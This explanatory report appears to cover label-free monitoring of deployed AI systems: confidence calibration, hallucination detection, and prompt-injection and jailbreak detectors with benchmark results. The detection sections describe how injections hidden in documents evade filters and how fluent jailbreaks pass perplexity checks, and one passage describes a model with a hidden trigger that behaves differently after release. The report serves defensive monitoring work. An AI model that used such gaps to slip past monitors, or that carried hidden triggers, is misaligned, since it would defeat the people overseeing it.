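The grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

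### Calibration error and the cut-off

To measure calibration, an analyst sorts labelled answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. The bank might get these results from 1,000 difficult test questions:

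| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 95% | 91% | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 75% | 80% | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 45% | 50% | 0.5 points |

The calibration error is 4.3 points. The gap between average confidence (86.0%) and overall accuracy (84.7%) is only 1.3 points, because overconfidence in the first bin partly cancels underconfidence in the others. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses ten, while *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adds an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence.

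Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning. If 97% of answers are right and every answer has a confidence score of 0.97, the calibration error is zero, but no cut-off can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, so the AUC is 0.5.

The cut-off determines how many answers count as low-confidence. In the bank's test, a cut-off of 0.6 would flag the 100 answers in the lowest bin, and one of 0.85 would flag about 300. Even a small change to the cut-off can matter when many answers share the same round score. In a test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. If 8% of the bank's answers had a score of exactly 0.80, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.81 would flag all of them.

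As with anomalous prompts, the number of low-confidence answers rises with traffic even when their share stays the same. If the bank's weekly questions rise from 100,000 to 150,000 and 4% of answers still fall below the cut-off, the count rises from 4,000 to 6,000, although the assistant has not become less reliable. The bank needs the count to plan staffing and the share to look for deterioration.

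### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the confidence scores. If the average score is 0.86, the estimated accuracy is 86%. The estimate is correct if the scores are calibrated on current traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives the same condition for safety classifiers and applies it to each type of verdict separately.

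Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which uses the share of low-confidence outputs to estimate the error rate. A team using it chooses the cut-off so that the share of baseline outputs below it equals the baseline error rate. If 3% of the bank's baseline answers were wrong, the cut-off is the score that separates the lowest-scoring 3% from the rest. If 5% of later answers fall below it, the estimated error rate is 5%. The scores do not have to be calibrated as probabilities, but the share below the cut-off has to keep matching the error rate.

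Confidence-based performance estimation goes further and predicts how many of a two-class classifier's alarms will be correct and how many will be false. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the calculation. Suppose a fraud model gives four payments calibrated fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and flags those at 0.5 or above. The two flagged payments should include 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 frauds on average, and the other two 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The estimated positive predictive value is 1.7/2, or 85%, and the estimated detection rate is 1.7/2.1, or 81%. Like average confidence, the method needs calibrated probabilities.

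### What happens when the data change

Garg and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Labelled baseline data and unlabelled current data determine the current accuracy only if an assumption fixes how inputs relate to correct answers. For example, the same new inputs could result from covariate shift or from label shift, with a different error rate in each case, so no single estimate would be right for both.

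They also tested the methods on image and text classifiers, first calibrating the scores on baseline data. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points.

| Data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet pictures, artificial corruption such as blur | 8.5 | 4.9 |
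| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living-17 pictures, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17 pictures, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The thresholded method did better in each of these tests, but both methods had their largest errors when the data contained new subgroups, such as a breed of dog missing from the training pictures. A monitoring team would particularly want a warning in that situation. Even the 1.6-point error on Amazon reviews would be too large for the bank, which needs to notice a rise in its fabrication rate from 3% to 4%.

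These figures do not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates tend to be too optimistic. It also finds larger errors for rare classes when one calibration covers all classes, and proposes a separate adjustment for each class. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates usually overstate performance under concept drift, because the drift damages the calibration the method relies on. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the method rather than from an experiment, but it fits the proof by Garg and colleagues. The bank could recalibrate its scores on current traffic, but it would need fresh labels.

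Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) report a more favourable result in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. On texts about climate change, their label-free monitor had a rank correlation of 0.90 with later errors, up to six years ahead, so higher readings generally went with higher error rates. Rank correlation does not measure how much the error rate rises, though, so a team would still need labels to decide which reading should trigger an alarm.

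### How well scores separate right from wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five data sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. The AUC averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and data set, which means that a random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random right one about 79% of the time. The average was 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier did even worse on types of question missing from its training data.

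The researchers withheld the source passages from the models because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The bank's assistant does have documents, and many of its remaining errors may come from outdated ones. Repeated answers based on the same outdated document will tend to agree, so semantic entropy is likely to do worse at finding these errors than the experiment suggests.

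For longer texts, the method first splits the text into claims and generates questions that each claim would answer. Farquhar and colleagues did this for 150 claims in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Semantic entropy again had the highest AUC. But when they discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims, slightly fewer errors remained if they had measured doubt by asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

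Producing ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal state, but performs somewhat worse than methods that need ten times the computation. A bank that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually has no access to that internal state.

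### Calibration of newer models

In a study with a preregistered analysis plan, Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

One set let the researchers vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. The models predicted a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and stated how likely the prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from United States life tables.

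| Permitted error | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |

Between the easiest and hardest versions, the chance of success fell by 82 points but confidence fell by only 46. An indicator based on these scores would have moved in the right direction but greatly understated the change. If customers start asking harder questions, the bank's share of low-confidence outputs could rise too little to trigger an alarm.

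ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence adds 0.81, while one with 30% confidence adds only 0.09. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence gives 0.1875.

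Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was one of the newest Google models in the test but did worse than the previous generation, so the bank can't assume that an update will preserve or improve calibration. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two scores are identical to three decimal places. The Brier score also reflects both accuracy and calibration, so it cannot fully separate the two.

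### Training for helpfulness and reasoning

Developers commonly train chat models with human ratings of their answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters prefer a confident tone, this training may teach the model to state more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Earlier work cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that such training distorts a model's internal probabilities. Neither 2026 study compared the same model before and after the training, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

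On the age-at-death questions, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the six chat models. But the two groups also differed in size and age. ffrench-Constant and colleagues controlled for these differences by running a single model, GPT-5, with different amounts of reasoning. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Some more reasoning seems to help, but the highest setting brought no further improvement.

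Reasoning training may have the opposite effect on questions without an answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test in which such training made models worse at declining to answer these questions. These findings are compatible, because a model can estimate its chances well when it must choose an option and still fail to decline when it isn't prompted for a probability.

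### Consistent and confident errors

All of these scores depend on signs of uncertainty, which a consistently wrong model may not show. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not address systematic errors, such as those learned from false training data.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often detectors miss such errors. The researchers put factual questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then repeated them with up to 30 rewordings and several settings. Some versions invited the model to say "I don't know". The researchers sorted the errors into three kinds and ran seven detectors based on uncertainty.

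| Kind of error | Share of errors | Average detector score | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some version of the question gets a right answer | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| No right answer, but the model sometimes expresses uncertainty | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% |
| No right answer and no expression of uncertainty | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% |

On average, the detectors missed half of the persistent confident errors, but their results varied widely (standard deviation 33.5 points). Detectors that used the model's internal state did better on these errors than those that relied on its words. Kim and colleagues call these errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

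Only 4% of errors were persistent with the invitation to say "I don't know", compared with 36% without it. The detectors missed 34.2% of the persistent errors in the second case. They saw only the original questions in both cases, so the invitation changed how the errors were classified but not the answers that the detectors scored. Either way, the detectors missed about 35% of all errors. The invitation may be more useful to the bank than the detectors, since it led the model to admit uncertainty on most questions that had otherwise produced persistent confident errors.

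Kim and colleagues compared kinds of error and did not follow an indicator over time, but their results suggest how the low-confidence share could fall while harm rises. Suppose the bank's assistant has two documents with different overdraft fees, the old £5 and the current £8. Customers ask about the fee 1,000 times a week, and the assistant gives each figure half the time. Ten sampled answers split about evenly, so their semantic entropy is around 0.69, and the bank counts all 1,000 answers as low-confidence. An employee then deletes the current document by mistake. Every answer now gives the old fee, and the semantic entropy falls to zero. Low-confidence answers drop from 4,000 to 3,000 a week, while wrong answers about the fee double from 500 to 1,000. Average confidence would probably rise too, so a label-free estimate would show an improvement.

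Good calibration in tests before release does not rule out such a failure. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can give identical predictions on all test data, and so have the same accuracy and calibration, yet behave differently after release. In their construction, one model responds to a feature that never occurs in the test data, such as a hidden trigger phrase. The proof covers only checks made before the feature appears, so someone who checks live answers could still find the fault.

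### Withholding doubtful answers and passing them to staff

A confidence score can be useful even if it doesn't catch every error. If the system withholds its most doubtful answers or passes them to a person, fewer wrong answers reach users. Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they left out the questions with the highest semantic entropy, and Shakhovska and colleagues report 28% fewer errors when their monitor decides which predictions to withhold.

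The size of the benefit depends on the cut-off. Suppose 3% of the bank's 100,000 weekly answers are wrong, and its score has an AUC of 0.79, as semantic entropy did. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the bank can choose between options such as these:

| Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Error rate among the rest |
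|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 1,300 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 31% | 5,800 | 16% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 44% | 11,000 | 12% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 62% | 21,300 | 9% | 1.5% |

The second option removes almost a third of the errors that would reach customers, but checking 5,800 answers at five minutes each would take about 480 hours a week. Withholding those answers without checking them would deny about 4,850 customers a correct answer.

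Kim and colleagues found that automatic correction, though cheaper, works badly for persistent errors. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the detected errors for which some rewording could produce the right answer, but only 2% of the persistent confident ones. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. A staff member with the right document should do better, although these experiments measured withholding and automatic correction, not human review.

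The overdraft example also shows that flagging can help staff catch wrong answers even though the weekly total is not a reliable indicator. While the two documents conflict, the bank can send all 1,000 doubtful answers to staff, who correct the wrong ones before customers see them. After the deletion, the system flags none of the overdraft answers, and 1,000 wrong ones reach customers. To find this fault, staff have to check some high-confidence answers too. A random sample of 400 would contain about four of the wrong overdraft answers on average.

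## Controlled tests of anomalous-prompt detection

An anomalous-prompt detector can raise an alarm before the system answers, which a confidence score cannot do. In controlled tests, the share of attacks these detectors find and the share of harmless prompts they flag both vary greatly with the test data.

### Three kinds of anomalous prompt

An unfamiliar topic suggests that people are using the system for something nobody has tested. If customers start asking the invented bank's assistant about divorce law, the likely harm is bad advice. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that language models learn from such a wide range of text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry. A bank can instead define "unfamiliar" by the assistant's purpose, as *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) does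 when it trains classifiers to recognise off-topic prompts. It uses prompts written by a language model, which may not represent what real users write.

Malformed or statistically unlikely text, such as a string of random characters, may come from a broken web form, a corrupted file or certain automated attacks. The most likely harm for the bank is a technical fault that leaves customers without a proper answer.

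A suspected attack is an input that seems meant to make the system break its rules. In a jailbreak, the user writes the attack, while in an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in an email, document or web page that the system reads for the user. The likely harm is that an outsider obtains private data or triggers a payment. It isn't always clear what counts as an attack. One of the bank's own documents may contain an instruction to ask for proof of address, and *PIShield* (2025) warns that legitimate instructions inside documents can cause false alarms.

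The bank should count the three kinds separately. Otherwise it can't tell whether a rise of 500 flagged prompts comes from a new use, a broken form or an attack.

### How the detectors work

Distance from baseline embeddings is mainly a test for unfamiliar topics. The team stores the average embedding of its baseline prompts and a covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new prompt with embedding x is

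d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix. If the embedding had only two numbers, uncorrelated with each other, a prompt three standard deviations from the average on one and four on the other would have a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) stores separate averages for safe and unsafe prompts and raises an alarm when a new prompt is too far from both. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, is also highly effective.

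If the team sets the threshold at the distance that 99% of baseline prompts fall below, the detector will flag about 1% of prompts even if traffic never changes.

Text likelihood is better suited to malformed text. Perplexity summarises the probabilities that a language model gives to the prompt's tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1, the prompt's perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 0.001, it is 1,000. The stored baseline is the model and the range of perplexities it gives to normal prompts, and a prompt is flagged if its perplexity exceeds a cut-off. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) first fine-tunes the model on safe conversations, so that high perplexity indicates a difference from those conversations. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against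 Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), perplexity filters should work only on attacks that people cannot read. Code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms because their perplexity is naturally high.

A developer can train a classifier to detect attacks directly, using labelled examples of attacks and harmless texts. The classifier gives each new prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the default alarm threshold is usually 0.5. Its baseline is the developer's training data, which may look nothing like the bank's traffic. A simpler detector flags any prompt that matches a list of known attack patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern matching detects at most about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

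Clustering can reveal new uses that no single prompt would show. The team sorts its baseline embeddings into clusters and stores each cluster's centre and share of traffic. Each week it assigns new prompts to the nearest centre and groups those far from every centre into new clusters. It raises an alarm when a new cluster passes a set size or an old one grows by more than a set amount. If 300 customers ask the bank's assistant to write school essays, their prompts look like isolated oddities until they are grouped into a cluster. Someone must then read a few of them to decide whether the new use is harmful.

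*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites WildTeaming, a 2024 project that found thousands of clusters of jailbreak tactics in real chatbot conversations. Clustering can therefore discover attacks that nobody had listed, but this result doesn't include a false alarm rate. Clustering would also probably miss ten attacks in a week, because they are too few to form a noticeable cluster.

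### Detection on unfamiliar data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen classifiers that screen what AI agents read. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email search or a payment service. Liu collected text known to be harmless by running the correct tool calls for tasks in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and recording what the tools returned. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and counted every output that changed as an injection. A third benchmark, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and programming advice.

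The table shows six of the detectors. The false alarm figures use each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The detection figures use the threshold that gives 1% false alarms in the same test.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Attacks detected, AgentDojo | Attacks detected, τ-bench | Attacks detected, BIPIA |
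|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A high detection rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high rate on another. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks used in the test. Horizon-Labs did best in both agent environments. Liu found none of the attacks from those environments in its training data, but its developer had trained it on text in a similar format. The AgentDojo detection rates are also imprecise because the test had only 585 harmless outputs, so the 1% threshold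 depends on the six or so with the highest scores. Liu chose that threshold on the same data, which favours the detectors.

False alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent environments, but tests on ordinary text did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change.

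Harmless prompts about security also cause many false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on familiar data and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections on subjects such as security and system instructions. Adding 419 harmless security-related prompts to its training data reduced false alarms from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%.

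A news story could therefore trigger the bank's alarm. Suppose a scam makes headlines and 2,000 more customers ask the assistant whether they should obey a message telling them to ignore security instructions. At a false alarm rate of 31%, the detector would flag 620 of these harmless questions.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detectors found between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. GPT-5.5, used as a judge model, had an AUC of 0.897 but found only 8.4%. The AUC covers every threshold, including many that raise false alarms too often for practical use, so it can make a detector look much better than it is.

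The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 found 1.2% of attacks in this test, compared with 69.4% in AgentDojo. The two results are compatible because most of the attacks that Lan and colleagues used came from BIPIA, where Liu also found this detector weak. Nearly all the harmless examples came from PIDS-Bench, which deliberately includes prompts that look suspicious.

Testing a detector on a data set that its developer left out of training gives a more realistic estimate of its performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this with 18 data sets and about 105,000 samples. It found that tests that mix all the data sets overstate the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026).

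They found a larger drop in their own experiments, where they trained five detectors on records of agent sessions from a benchmark called AgentDrift. These detectors had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing, while the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. Part of the explanation is that a detector can score well on AgentDrift by learning quirks of its artificial text without learning anything about attacks. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of its harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones.

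### False alarms when attacks are rare

The bank's filter in the earlier example finds 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. With 50 attacks among 100,000 weekly prompts, about 4% of its alarms are correct. With only 10 attacks, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) is 0.9%. For half of its alarms to be correct at that attack rate, the filter could flag only 0.009% of harmless prompts, or about one in 11,000.

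Existing tests are usually too small to confirm such a low rate. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs in Liu's two agent environments. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 0.16%, which would mean 160 false alarms a week at the bank. Confirming a rate of 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The four detectors tested in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) had false alarm rates of 0.1% to 2.2%, which would mean 100 to 2,200 false alarms a week.

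Attacks are so common in test data that the results understate the share of alarms that would be false where attacks are rare. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each model. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Shire and Kim calculate that their best classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, would fall from 89% with one attack in ten prompts to 7% with one in a thousand. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on detection at low false alarm rates.

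A detector could be nearly useless against rare injections and still be useful against everyday misuse of a public chatbot, which is more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts the share of malicious user queries in real deployments at roughly 8%. At that share, the detector in the bank example would raise 7,200 correct alarms and 920 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 89%.

The weekly total is an even weaker signal. When a detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a week, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 31. Ten attacks add only nine alarms, too few to notice. It would take more than 100 additional attacks to raise the total three standard deviations above its average, even if the false alarm rate never changed.

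### Grouping alarms by user, session or source

Grouping flagged prompts by customer can reduce false alarms if an attacker tries repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 customers each send ten prompts a week, and the bank investigates a customer only after a minimum number of flagged prompts. The table uses the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate.

| Flagged prompts required | Harmless customers flagged | Attackers found if one customer sends all ten attacks | Attackers found if ten customers send one attack each |
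|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 960 | 1 of 1 | about 9 of 10 |
| 2 | about 43 | 1 of 1 | about 1 of 10 |
| 3 | about 1 | 1 of 1 | almost none |

Requiring three flagged prompts from the same customer raises the positive predictive value from 0.9% to about 50% if one customer makes all the attempts. If ten customers make one attempt each, the rule misses nearly all of them.

These figures assume that detector errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one prompt does not make another more likely for the same customer. That is often unrealistic, because people tend to write about the same subjects in the same style. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 false alarms come from 100 harmless customers who work in computer security, and the detector flags half of their prompts. The overall false alarm rate is still 1%, but the three-prompt rule flags about 95 harmless customers instead of one.

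Liu's results suggest that how much false alarms cluster within tasks depends on the detector. AgentDojo had about 3.5 harmless outputs per task, and Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of them. If its errors were independent and all tasks had the same length, about 74% of tasks would have contained a false alarm, but only 54% did. For ProtectAI v2, the expected share was 71% and the actual share was 69%. The bank could run the same comparison on its own harmless traffic before choosing a rule.

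Even when a detector scores whole sessions, most of its alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be correct. Its positive predictive value would fall from 7.6% to 3.9% if all the harmless sessions were designed to resemble attacks.

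Grouping alarms by source suits indirect injections, because many sessions may read the same document. If 1,000 false alarms come from 40 documents, staff need to check only those 40. A detector normally gives the same text the same score each time, so a hundred alarms about one document are no stronger evidence of an attack than one alarm, although they show how many sessions the document reached.

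### What a count of flagged prompts measures

A count of suspected attacks measures how often attacks reach the system, not how often they succeed. In the AgentDojo records that Abbasi and colleagues used, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and 94.7% of failed ones. A detector that recognises these phrases would give almost the same count whether every attack worked or none did. For the bank, a rise from 10 to 50 attacks is less urgent if all of them fail than if one leads to a payment.

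Monitoring the agent's actions comes closer to measuring whether attacks succeed. The monitor AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of successful attacks and 6% of failed ones. It also flagged 4% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack. The agent will already have acted by the time the monitor raises an alarm, unless the monitor can stop the action first.

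An update to the detector can also change the count. On the same harmless AgentDojo outputs, ProtectAI flagged 3.5% in version 1 and 30.1% in version 2, while Prompt Guard went from 31.9% to 0.6% with the larger version 2 model. At these rates, if the bank had 100,000 harmless prompts a week, its count would rise from 3,500 to about 30,000 with the ProtectAI update and fall from about 32,000 to 600 with the Prompt Guard update.

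Even retraining on the same data can make an old threshold unsuitable. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An updated detector therefore needs a new threshold as well as a new baseline.

Harmful requests in ordinary language may not raise the count of anomalous prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of about 3,000 fluent prompts, 346 of which succeeded as jailbreaks. Some harmful requests don't try to override the system's rules. A customer who wants to steal from an elderly relative might ask the bank's assistant how to gain access to someone else's account, which honest carers also commonly ask. The topic is familiar, the sentence is well formed, and it contains no hidden instructions. To find such misuse, the bank would have to examine what people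 intend to do with the answers, which a single prompt often doesn't reveal.

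## Records from deployed prediction systems

Controlled tests can show whether an alarm detects a change, but only records from real use can show whether the alarm comes before harm. Hospitals and lenders have some of the best records for this because they eventually learn the outcome of most cases, such as whether a patient developed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or whether a borrower repaid. These outcomes serve as labels, so an analyst can compare an indicator's past alarms with the errors that followed.

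The drawback is that outcomes take time to arrive. Credit models usually have a 12-month outcome period, so if a bank's model becomes less accurate in January, the bank will have made another year of loans before it has full results for the January ones. Sepsis usually develops within hours or days, but according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), verified labels for clinical AI in general are often late or impossible to obtain.

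### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Each alert warns about one patient. A change in the share of patients with an alert is drift in the model's output.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation covering 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as flagged if the score ever reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

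| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports an AUC of 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure. Many of the correct alerts added little, because only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

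Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about which patients to label as having sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise. The same model can therefore have different accuracy figures on the same patients, depending on the definition used.

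The alerts also came late. When the model had only data from before patients received tests or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score was partly a lagging indicator of the doctor's judgement.

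The Epic sepsis model's results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

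### Alert volume as COVID-19 arrived

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. It counts at most one alert per patient per day and aligns the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
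|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the fall to 6,634 patients would have raised the ratio of alerts to patients to 14%. Additional alerts raised it to 21%.

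The University of Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. A control chart might have prompted a review earlier. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share averaged 9.0%, and a limit three standard deviations above that average would have been 10.3%. The share passed this limit one week after the first case. The number of alerts would have passed its limit, about 1,047 a day, two weeks later, because falling patient numbers masked the change. These calculations use the combined figures for all the hospitals. A single hospital's figures would vary more, so it would need wider limits.

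Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct, so the rise in volume is not evidence of worse care. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals design their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections. The alert share would have been an early sign of the burden on nurses, but nobody knows whether it would also have been a sign of more errors.

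### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Epic, that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

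Researchers tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
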